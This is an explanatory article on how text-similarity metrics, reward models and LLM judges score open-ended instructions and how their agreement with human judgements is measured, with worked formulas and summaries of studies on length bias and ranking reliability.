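# Reward models and text-similarity metrics as scorers of open-ended instruction-following

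## The scorers and the human judgements they are checked against

Developers of large language models need to know how well a model does what its users ask. They can check its answer to an arithmetic problem or a multiple-choice question against the correct one. But many everyday requests have no single correct answer, and people are too slow and too expensive to read everything a model writes during training and testing. Developers therefore rely on automatic scorers, programs that give each answer a number or a verdict, which they hope matches what a careful reader would have decided.

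Text-similarity metrics, the older kind of scorer, come from research on machine translation and summarisation. They measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text that someone already considers good. Reward models are neural networks trained on human or AI preferences between answers. They score an answer given only the instruction, without a reference text. Developers also prompt general-purpose language models to judge answers.

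### An instruction with no answer key

Suppose a user types: "Write a message inviting my neighbours to a barbecue on Saturday at six. Keep it under 40 words." One model replies: "Hi all! We're lighting the barbecue on Saturday at six and would love your company. Bring a chair and something to drink, we'll see to the food. Children and dogs welcome." Another replies: "Dear neighbours, please join us for a barbecue in our garden this Saturday, 6 pm. Let us know by Thursday whether you can come."

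Both messages work as invitations. Apart from function words, they share only "barbecue" and "Saturday", and which is better depends on the neighbours. The instruction is open-ended, meaning that many different answers satisfy it equally well. Nobody could list every good invitation, so there is no answer key to mark against. Somebody can choose one good invitation as a reference answer to compare others with, but a message is not wrong just because it differs from the reference.

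In this example, following the instruction means meeting the stated constraints (Saturday, six o'clock, fewer than 40 words) and serving the message's purpose, which is to make the neighbours want to come. A few lines of code can count the words. It is harder to check whether the message serves its purpose, and developers use learned scorers or people mainly for this part.

Open-ended requests are common. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort short English requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. It classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed, and more than half of the open-ended ones asked for some kind of creative content. Benchmarks with firm answer keys tend to leave out open-ended requests. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) dropped them from *VerifyBench*, a test for systems that check answers against a known solution, and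 kept numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice selections and text strings.

### What each scorer takes in and puts out

| Scorer | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity metric (BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore) | The answer and one or more reference answers | A number for how closely they resemble each other |
| Scalar reward model | The instruction and the answer | A single number for quality |
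| LLM judge | A written prompt with the instruction and one or two answers, sometimes also a reference | A grade, or a verdict on which answer is better |

A similarity metric compares a response with a reference and does not use the instruction. BLEU and ROUGE compare words and word sequences, while BERTScore compares vector representations of the words. If the reference is the first barbecue message, a copy of it with "Sunday" in place of "Saturday" will score very well, and the second message will score badly.

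A reward model reads the instruction and needs no reference answer. Its scores have no unit, and Yan and colleagues point out that their scale varies widely between reward models. A score of 4 therefore means little except in comparison with the same model's score for another answer to the same instruction.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate or compare answers. It can read two answers side by side, whereas a reward model scores each one separately and the higher score wins (*JudgeBench*, 2024). *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) had ten language models judge responses in four ways: giving a mark from 0 to 100, choosing a label from "very bad" to "very good", answering yes or no to whether the response was good (the score being the probability of "yes"), and comparing the response with one from a fixed rival model. The choice of method affected the results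 nearly as much as the choice of language model, so findings about LLM judges are specific to the models and prompts tested.

Researchers also classify scorers as reference-based or reference-free, depending on whether they need a reference answer as input. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, a survey by Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), lists the usual complaints about reference-based scorers: people must write and check the references, a single reference is often not enough because the same information can be expressed equally well in many ways, and poor references make the scores unreliable.

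Similarity metrics are always reference-based and scalar reward models are normally reference-free, but an LLM judge can be either, and Yan and colleagues describe reward systems for mathematical reasoning that receive the known solution along with the answer. A language model can also write the reference. Ito and colleagues classify scoring against a generated reference as reference-free because no human has to write anything, but it is reference-based by the definition above because the metric still needs a reference answer.

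### Checking a scorer against people

Researchers test a scorer by collecting human judgements and measuring how well the scorer reproduces them. People either compare two answers to the same instruction or rate one answer on a scale. The best-known source of comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu et al., 2025) reports that the site had gathered more than 1.5 million votes on over 100 models by January 2025.

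The simplest check is pairwise agreement, the share of answer pairs in which the scorer gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. If people preferred the first barbecue message and a reward model scores it 2.1 and the second 1.4, that pair counts as agreement, regardless of the size of the gap.

Where people have given ratings, researchers compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how far high scores go together with high ratings. Pearson's coefficient uses the values themselves, and Spearman's uses their rank order. Correlations depend on how widely the rated material varies. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, repeat a warning from earlier work that a single very good or very bad system can inflate Pearson's coefficient. Conversely, when Jiang and colleagues correlated the scores of six reward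 models and four LLM judges with human ratings, the correlations for both kinds of scorer dropped once only answers of similar human-rated quality remained. Part of such a drop is mechanical, because any imperfect scorer looks worse when the easy distinctions are gone. This is still the relevant case for open-ended instructions, because good answers to them are often about equally good.

The third check concerns whole models ("systems" in this literature). A developer often wants to know only which of two models writes better invitations, not which of two invitations is better. Researchers combine a scorer's results over many instructions, for instance by averaging scores or counting wins, into a system-level ranking and compare it with one derived from human votes. A common measure is Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share that they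 order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

A scorer can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. In an invented example, three systems, A, B and C, answer the same ten instructions, which gives 30 pairs of answers.

| Systems compared | People prefer the first system | Scorer X prefers the first | X agrees with people | Scorer Y prefers the first | Y agrees with people |
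|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| B and C | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A and C | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pairwise agreement | | | 18 of 30 (60%) | | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Ranking by total wins | A, B, C | A, B, C | | B, A, C | |

Scorer X is wrong on 12 of the 30 pairs but still gets the ranking right, because its mistakes go in both directions and largely cancel. Scorer Y makes only three mistakes, but all three favour B over A, which is enough to put the wrong system first. Gera and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that a ranking depends on how errors are spread across systems as well as how many there are. They ranked 63 systems with 48 judging set-ups, including both reward models and LLM judges, and the set-ups that did better on single pairs did not always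 produce the better ranking.

Averaging many votes can give a system ranking close to the human one even when a judge agrees weakly with humans on single votes, but it doesn't always. In a preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. They measured agreement on single votes with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30, yet its system ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, meaning that 34 of 36 system pairs were in the same order. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, or 21 of 36 pairs. The median tau across all five judges was 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold for stable rankings that the study had set in advance.

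Before LLM judges were in use, *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) had already reported that word-based metrics could be reasonable indicators for whole systems but were unreliable on single sentences. Wei and Jia analysed the problem statistically, using data from translation and summarisation. They found that human judgements are right on average but vary a lot, while metrics vary little but have a fixed bias. If the bias is small, a metric can order two translation systems more reliably than a handful of human judgements can. Adding test items does not remove the bias, and its size depends on the task. BLEU contradicted the human order on 14% of pairs of translation systems, and ROUGE did so on 30% of pairs of summarisation systems. These figures do not apply to open-ended instructions, where references are a much poorer guide.

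Gao and colleagues found that LLM judges which reproduced the overall Chatbot Arena ranking well became much less accurate when the systems were close in strength. This matters because a developer choosing between two versions of one model is usually comparing systems of similar strength.

### Why nobody reaches 100%, and what counts as zero

Suppose seven people in ten prefer the first barbecue message, and a dataset records the vote of one person chosen at random. A scorer does best by always choosing the first message, which matches the recorded vote 70% of the time. Two people chosen at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Agreement between people is therefore a useful yardstick but not a strict upper limit, since a scorer that always picks the majority's choice can exceed it.

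Such disagreement is normal for open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people about each of 500 answer pairs and often found them split, sometimes almost evenly across the options. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The study's LLM judge matched the most common label more often when more of the people agreed. Judgements on narrower questions depend less on taste. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether a response violated a given rubric. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time and with an LLM judge 86.7% of the time, so the judge had almost no room to improve by that measure.

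When each pair has only one human vote, it is hard to tell whether the judge or the voter is responsible for a mismatch. In the study by Han and Kim, three judges from different providers all contradicted the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons they decided, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have had unusual taste. Telling these explanations apart would require several votes on the same pair.

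Random guessing gives 50% agreement when one of two answers must win, so a scorer with 60% agreement is only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Kappa corrects for chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge matched the human labels of MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, in 84.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.51. The percentage leaves out ties, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

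Chance is too low a baseline, however, because people tend to vote for longer answers. A rule that always prefers the longer answer, the length baseline, scores well above 50% without any information about content. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested this rule on 889 Chatbot Arena prompts, and it scored 65.1%. On the same prompts, a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 76.7%, which is almost 27 points above chance but under 12 points above the length baseline. BLEU with a single reference written by a very small language model scored 60.9%, above chance but below the length baseline. The length baseline has to be computed on the same answer pairs as the scorer's result, since it depends on how much the answers differ in length and how much length influenced the voters.

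### Preference is not the same as instruction-following

All these checks treat the human vote as correct. But a vote only records which answer somebody liked better, and people can like an answer that ignores part of the instruction. For example, a third barbecue message might be funny and include a hint about parking, but run to 70 words. A voter who doesn't count words may well prefer it to the other two. A scorer that marks it down for exceeding the 40-word limit then gets a lower agreement score, although it judged the constraint correctly. It is unclear how often this happens in large vote collections, because the votes come without reasons.

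In Han and Kim's study, two inexpensive judges matched Arena voters more closely than two larger models from Anthropic did. Han and Kim conclude only that these judges' preferences are closer to the voters', not that their verdicts are more correct. Some benchmarks measure agreement with human preferences and correctness separately. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, tests scorers on 16,038 human preference pairs and on 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled responses each, whose correctness can be verified. For open-ended instructions, only explicit constraints and facts can be verified in this way. Human preference is still the best available standard for tone, usefulness and charm.

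## How similarity metrics score an answer, and why one reference says little

Once someone has written a reference answer, a similarity metric can compare any number of new answers to it with almost no extra work. Besides BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, researchers use embedding cosine, which compares one vector per text.

A small invented example helps to show how they work. The instruction is "Suggest one way to thank a colleague, in at most eight words." The reference answer is "Write her a short note by hand." Two models reply:

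- Answer A: "Take him out for lunch on Friday."
- Answer B: "Write her a short note by email and copy the whole team."

Answer A is a good suggestion in seven words. Answer B has twelve words, so it breaks the limit.

### BLEU

BLEU dates from 2002 and became the most widely used metric in machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes a precision pₙ, the fraction of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Six of answer B's twelve single words occur in the reference, as do five of its eleven two-word sequences, four of its ten three-word sequences, and three of its nine four-word sequences.

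BLEU clips these counts, so a word in the answer can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "note" once, clipping lowers the single-word precision of the answer "note note note" from 1 to 1/3.

The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

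Here c and r are the lengths of the answer and the reference in words. Answer B is longer than the reference, so its penalty factor is 1 and its score is (6/12 × 5/11 × 4/10 × 3/9)^(1/4), or about 0.42. Answer A shares no word with the reference, so it scores 0.

The penalty exists because precision alone favours very short answers, which contain few words that could fail to match. But it can also penalise an answer for brevity that the user asked for. "Write her a short note" has five words and all four of its precisions are 1, yet the penalty reduces its score to e^(−0.4), about 0.67, even though the instruction sets a maximum length and no minimum.

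In its original form, BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing. It is unreliable on a single short answer, because one precision of zero makes the whole score zero. Researchers who need a score for each answer therefore add a small amount to the zero counts, which is called smoothing, so the scores depend partly on the smoothing method.

### ROUGE-L

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, published a package of metrics for evaluating automatic summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared single words and shared word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If L is the length of that series, then:

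precision = L / number of words in the answer

recall = L / number of words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Answer B, the series is "write her a short note by", so L is 6. Precision is 6/12, recall is 6/7, and F1 is 0.63. For Answer A, L and F1 are both 0.

Both metrics penalize a change of word order. "By hand, write her a short note" means exactly what the reference means and uses the same seven words. But the longest common subsequence is only "write her a short note", so the ROUGE-L F1 is 0.71. BLEU-4 is also 0.71. The paraphrase therefore scores only a little higher on ROUGE-L than Answer B, which breaks the instruction.

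### BERTScore

BLEU and ROUGE-L treat "note" and "letter" as no more alike than "note" and "lunch". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second sentence means the same as the reference.

BERTScore measures degrees of similarity between tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of counting exact matches. A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "note" gets different vectors in "a short note" and "a musical note". The metric then computes the cosine similarity of every token in the answer with every token in the reference. This is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they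 point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Each token is then paired with its most similar counterpart in the other text. For a reference with m tokens rᵢ and an answer with k tokens aⱼ:

recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, aⱼ)

precision = (1/k) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, aⱼ)

F1 combines precision and recall as in ROUGE-L. Suppose the reference is "handwritten note" and the answer is "short handwritten letter". Suppose also that the similarity is 0.95 between the two occurrences of "handwritten", 0.80 between "note" and "letter", and 0.50 between "short" and its best match. Recall is then (0.95 + 0.80)/2, or 0.88, and precision is (0.50 + 0.95 + 0.80)/3, or 0.75. Saying more than the reference, as the answer does with "short", lowers precision but not recall.

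BERTScore has two optional refinements. The first gives rare words more weight, using the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain the word. The second makes the scores easier to read. Raw scores fall into a narrow band near the top of the scale even for unrelated sentences, so Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences, took the average score b, and rescaled every score to (score − b)/(1 − b). Unrelated texts then score around 0, and the ranking of answers stays the same.

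Zhang and colleagues validated BERTScore on machine translation and image captioning. Across 16 systems that translated German into English, average BERTScore F1 had a correlation of 0.999 with human scores, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. Both correlations are very high, but the German sentence leaves a translator little choice about what to say, so a good reference translation contains most of what any other good translation must contain. An instruction such as the one about the colleague determines very little of an answer's content.

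### Embedding cosine

The simplest way to compare meanings is to turn each whole text into a single vector, its embedding, and compute the cosine of the two:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u is the embedding of the answer, v is the embedding of the reference, and u · v is their inner product. Many encoders are trained on pairs of texts to give similar vectors to paraphrases and texts on the same subject, and dissimilar vectors to unrelated texts. Word order and exact wording affect the score much less than they affect BLEU, and so do small but important details, because one vector represents the whole text.

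### The instruction is not an input

The four formulas above depend only on the reference and the answer, so none of them includes the eight-word limit. If the user had asked for at least ten words instead, Answer B would meet the limit and Answer A would break it, but every score would stay the same. The user's request can affect the scores only to the extent that the reference reflects it.

Evaluators often compensate for the narrowness of a single reference by using several and keeping the highest score. If we add "Take him out for coffee on Friday" as a second reference, six of Answer A's seven words appear in it, in the same order.

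| | Words | Within the limit | ROUGE-L F1, first reference | BLEU-4, first reference | ROUGE-L F1, both references | BLEU-4, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Answer B | 12 | No | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The better answer now scores higher, although neither the answers nor the instruction have changed. The ranking depends entirely on which suggestion the reference writer happened to think of. A third answer, "Praise her work at the next team meeting", uses exactly eight words and is at least as good as Answer A. Its ROUGE-L score is only 0.13 against each reference, all of it from the word "her".

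A high similarity score is more informative than a low one. A high score shows that the answer resembles an acceptable one, although it may still differ in a way that makes it bad. A low score can mean that the answer is bad or only that it differs from the reference, and for open-ended instructions the latter is often more likely. Adding references, including ones written by language models, reduces this problem, but no practical number of them will cover every good answer to an instruction such as "Write a thank-you note to a colleague."

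BERTScore and embedding cosine can give credit for similar meaning even when the words differ. They would probably score Answer A as closer to the reference than a sentence about tax law, but that wouldn't show that they can also distinguish a good suggestion from a mediocre one.

### On topic, but which answer is better?

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, examined this with questions such as "What is the least stressful job?" from r/AskReddit, a forum where people ask strangers for opinions and anecdotes. They sampled 15,000 popular questions from September 2025 and had five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer each one in under 50 words. After they removed questions that any model refused to answer, 11,528 remained. The references were all the direct replies people had posted, with a median of 14 per question.

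To see how much of a score comes from content, the researchers also computed a random floor by scoring the same replies against an answer the same model had given to a different question. For example, replies about the least stressful job might be scored against an answer about pop tart flavours. The floor shows the score that any short piece of fluent English gets from a metric.

They expressed both comparisons as Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A d of 0.8 or more conventionally counts as large. All scores in the table below have a maximum of 100, and the BERTScore figures are rescaled.

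| Metric | Averages of the five models | Random floor | Largest gap between two models (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words only) | 21.1 to 22.6 | 16.6 | Below 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore precision | 16.7 to 27.1 | 9.5 | 0.63 |
| Embedding cosine (MPNet encoder) | 28.6 to 29.2 | 4.7 | Below 0.1 |

Embedding cosine clearly separated real answers from random ones, with a d of about 2. But it gave all five models nearly the same average, so it was no use for choosing between them.

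The study had no human ratings of quality, which would be needed to say which model was better. Krishnappa and colleagues had three LLM judges rate the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters and is 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for how well an answer reflected the replies. Those values include the random pairings, which are easy to spot. On the real answers, the judges also separated the five models only weakly.

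BERTScore precision ranked the five models almost exactly from tersest to wordiest, so its apparent ability to rank them largely reflected answer length. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 12 words per answer and came first, while Granite 3.1 and Llama 3.1 averaged 32 to 33 words and came last. Precision averages over every token in the answer, and the human replies were short, so each additional token in a long answer is one more that may lack a close match. When the researchers fitted a single regression of the score on word count across all five models and compared the residuals, the largest gap between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09. For BERTScore F1, it fell from 0.53 to 0.11.

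This kind of correction can remove too much, because if the shorter answers were better, the regression would have removed part of that difference too. The five models may also have been close in quality. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell whether they were or the metrics failed to detect the differences. One metric, MoverScore, kept its modest separation between the models, which went from 0.37 to 0.34 after the correction. MoverScore compares word vectors as BERTScore does, but spreads each word's weight over several counterparts. Length does not explain the difference it still found between the models, but that difference is not necessarily one of quality.

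Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that cosine behaves this way because of how the encoders were trained. An encoder trained to place texts on the same subject close together will give five sensible answers to one question almost the same embedding. They did not test this with an encoder trained differently, so it remains a plausible hypothesis. Embedding cosine is useful for catching answers that are entirely off topic, but for capable models, those are rarely the answers a developer needs help with.

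### How much the type of task matters

Opinion questions are an extreme case. *Human Response-Guided Evaluation of Instruction Following in Language Models* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared scorers on a wider range of instructions. Its benchmark is called HREF. The study's LLM judges are now old, but it is still useful because it breaks down the results by task and includes human-written references.

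The researchers took 438 instructions from 11 types of task, each with a human-written response. For each instruction, they paired an answer from each of four models with one from Llama-3.1-405B, choosing two longer than Llama's and two shorter. Four people judged each of the resulting 1,752 pairs without seeing the human-written response, and they could declare a tie.

Agreement in this study is how often a scorer's verdict matches the most common verdict among three of the four people, averaged over all ways of choosing the three. Human agreement is calculated the same way, by comparing the fourth person with the other three. Random choice scores 48.2% overall because of the ties, and people scored 67.0%.

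Both similarity metrics give a higher score to whichever answer is closer to the human-written response. The embedding column below uses vectors from RoBERTa-Large. The judge is Llama-3.1-70B.

| Type of task | Embedding similarity | ROUGE | LLM judge, no reference | LLM judge with human reference | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed question answering | 68.8% | 70.3% | 64.8% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
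| Reasoning over numerical data | 70.0% | 61.0% | 66.8% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Fact checking | 71.5% | 70.3% | 69.0% | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Open question answering | 60.5% | 57.3% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.5% |
| Extraction | 69.9% | 65.0% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| Generation | 64.1% | 58.0% | 64.1% | 70.3% | 66.3% |
| Classification | 61.9% | 50.0% | 66.0% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| Summarisation | 61.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
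| Multi-document synthesis | 55.5% | 61.5% | 63.5% | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Rewriting | 64.8% | 70.4% | 73.4% | 75.4% | 69.9% |
| Brainstorming | 48.4% | 52.4% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| All | 62.5% | 60.3% | 66.2% | 67.9% | 67.0% |

The result is clearest for brainstorming, where embedding similarity matched people's preferences 48.4% of the time and random choice would have matched them 46.3% of the time. The LLM judge reached 65.3% without a reference. A person who asks what to look for when buying a car can get two excellent lists that barely overlap, and closeness to a third list is almost no help in predicting which one people will prefer. Even the LLM judge agreed with people slightly less often when given the human-written list.

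In closed question answering, the instruction comes with a passage that contains the answer. Embedding similarity reached 68.8% on these tasks, compared with 64.8% for the judge without a reference. On fact-checking tasks, embedding similarity did as well as people, reaching 71.5% compared with the judge's 69.0%. In both kinds of task, the human-written response contains specific information that a good answer must also include.

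These small leads of two to four points can easily arise by chance, because the 438 instructions are split into 11 categories, with about 40 in each on average. The gap of almost 17 points in brainstorming is much harder to explain that way. Length also plays a part. In closed question answering, a rule that always picks the shorter answer scored 65.6%, which is above the judge without a reference and about three points below embedding similarity. The usual length baseline, which picks the longer answer, scored 28.3%. If the human-written responses were brief, a metric could have gained some of its agreement by favouring brief answers.

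Some rows don't fit a simple division between open and closed tasks. Generation includes open-ended requests such as a poem about tacos, yet embedding similarity and the judge tied at 64.1%. In rewriting, ROUGE did much better than embedding similarity, perhaps because a good rewrite keeps many of the original words. How much a reference helps also depends on the scorer as well as the task. In fact checking, the reference worked well for the similarity metrics, but giving it to the Llama judge lowered agreement by five points.

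Lyu and colleagues also replaced the human-written responses with ones from GPT-4 Turbo. LLM judges agreed with people more often when they had the human-written reference, while embedding similarity and ROUGE did better with the generated one. The researchers attribute this to style. Answers from language models resemble one another in syntax and tone more than they resemble human writing, so a human-written reference adds differences that have little to do with quality. All of the LLM judges strongly preferred model answers when comparing them directly with the human-written ones. The judges may be biased, but a reference also need not be better than the answer being scored, and a similarity metric cannot reward an answer for improving on the reference.

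None of these figures covers scalar reward models, because the study compared only similarity metrics and prompted LLM judges.

### When good answers look alike: German law exams

Some long answers leave the writer little freedom. In a German law exam, students receive a set of facts and write a full legal opinion. They are expected to name the legal rule, define its requirements, apply each one to the facts and state the result. Two good solutions to the same case will cite many of the same provisions and use many of the same technical phrases.

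Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested language models on such cases in *BenGER*. For each of 15 newly written cases, they selected three solutions: one by an unaided person, one by a person working with AI and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded all 45 solutions without knowing where they came from. BLEU, a metric from 2002, had a correlation of 0.70 with the average human grade, and ROUGE had 0.68. Both were fairly close to the 0.76 of the study's main LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, which was given the case, a grading scheme and the reference solution.

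Embedding similarity did much worse, with a correlation of 0.32 on the 22 solutions the researchers computed it for. This fits the pattern in the Reddit data, since all solutions to a case are about the same subject and a single vector may not capture whether a solution applies the right provision. MoverScore, which works with individual word vectors, reached 0.85 on the same 22 solutions. A sample this small can at best suggest which metric works better.

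There are three reasons to interpret the 0.70 correlation cautiously. First, the human reviewers graded against the reference solution, so some correlation with similarity to that solution is built into the design. Second, the solutions varied widely in quality, which tends to raise correlations. Reviewers gave those by Llama 4 about 20 points out of 100 on average and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro about 76. Third, the solutions differed in length. Llama 4 wrote around 700 words per case and GPT-5.4 about 2,200, and the brevity penalty lowers BLEU for a solution much shorter than the reference. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, the association weakened but did not disappear.

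A second set of questions from the same study shows that BLEU works well only under narrow conditions. These 531 short items ask about a legal principle and require a yes or no with a brief explanation. Across more than 6,000 model answers, BLEU's correlation with an LLM judge's scores was only 0.13. The earlier 0.70 was based on human graders, so the two figures are not directly comparable. On the full exam cases, however, BLEU's correlation with the same judge was 0.58 for the 15 new cases and 0.42 for 581 published ones. One likely reason for the lower correlation on the short items is that a brief explanation can use all the right terms and still reach the wrong conclusion. A long opinion has much more text in which knowledge, or the lack of it, can show.

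### Which instructions make one reference informative

A simple check is to have two competent people answer the same instruction independently and score one answer against the other. If two good answers score no higher against each other than a good answer scores against a poor one, the reference cannot help to choose between models. The two references for thanking a colleague, "Write her a short note by hand" and "Take him out for coffee on Friday", fail this check because they share no words and so have a ROUGE-L score of 0 against each other.

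One reference is most informative when the instruction or its source material determines most of the answer's content. Translation is the classic case. Extracting a date from a document, answering a question from a supplied passage and solving a legal case by a prescribed method are nearly as constrained. One reference is least informative for brainstorming and requests for opinions or advice. Many everyday instructions determine some of the content and leave the rest open. A reference for the barbecue invitation can help to check that the day and time are there, but it is of little use for judging whether the neighbours will feel welcome.

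A word-based metric can score answers badly even when the question is narrow. Suppose the question is which anaesthetic surgeons used first, the passage names ether, and the reference is "Ether was the first anaesthetic used in surgery". The correct answer "Ether" has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.22 because it covers only one of the reference's eight words, while the wrong answer "Chloroform was the first anaesthetic used in surgery" scores 0.88. A single reference works well here only if the answers have a similar length and form, or if the scorer compares only the word that matters.

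## How a reward model scores an answer without a reference

People compare pairs of answers to thousands of instructions, and a reward model learns its standard of quality from their choices. Developers then use the model to score answers that nobody has labelled.

### Training on comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out the procedure for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They gathered 64,832 comparisons, in which hired labellers read a post and chose the better of two summaries. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a subset of the comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so even careful labelling leaves a lot of disagreement in the training data.

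For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each instruction. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), these pairs are so similar that scattering them through the training data made the reward model overfit, so the developers processed all the pairs from one instruction together.

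The reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, which turns a text into a series of vectors and uses the last one to predict the next token. Developers add a small layer that turns the last vector into a single number instead:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here x is the instruction, y is the answer, h(x, y) is the network's vector at the end of the answer, and u is a list of weights learned in training. The network has processed both texts by the end of the answer, so the score can depend on how well the answer fits the instruction.

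Most developers link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.69. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer the person actually chose:

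loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of that choice. This factor is 0.31 if the person chose A and 0.69 if the person chose B, so wrong predictions change the model more.

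If seven in ten people prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap between the scores therefore predicts how one-sided a vote would be, not how much better one answer is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a major difference that people disagree about.

Some labellers also record how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers usually keep only the choice itself. Llama 2 used the strength as well, training its reward model to put a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was stronger. Llama 3 dropped this because it brought little further improvement at larger scale.

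After training, a reward model scores a new answer in one pass through the network. Developers can use the scores to compare systems, train a language model, or choose the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, a method called best-of-N.

### What the model gains and loses without a reference

Unlike a similarity metric, a reward model can score a twelve-word suggestion for thanking a colleague differently when the word limit changes, though it may miscount the words. It can also give high scores to both a handwritten note and an invitation to lunch. Its standard comes from many judgements on many subjects rather than from one writer's idea of a good answer.

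The drawback is that nobody can read the standard a reward model applies, because it is spread over millions or billions of weights. The training data don't contain it either, since each label records which answer won but not why. With ROUGE, an evaluator who doubts a score can look at the reference and see which words the answer was missing.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a reward model may learn to reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant, if most of the preferred answers in its dataset are detailed or polite. The model can also learn labellers' habits. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a habit such as choosing the familiar format without much thought. A close fit to the labels therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned what people would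 prefer on reflection.

The preference data also limit where the scores are useful. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. The models picked the correct solution in 97.1% of held-out pairs from the same source, but their accuracy on general chat and programming was 50.5%, no better than guessing. Preference datasets for general use are much broader, but they too cover some kinds of instruction better than others.

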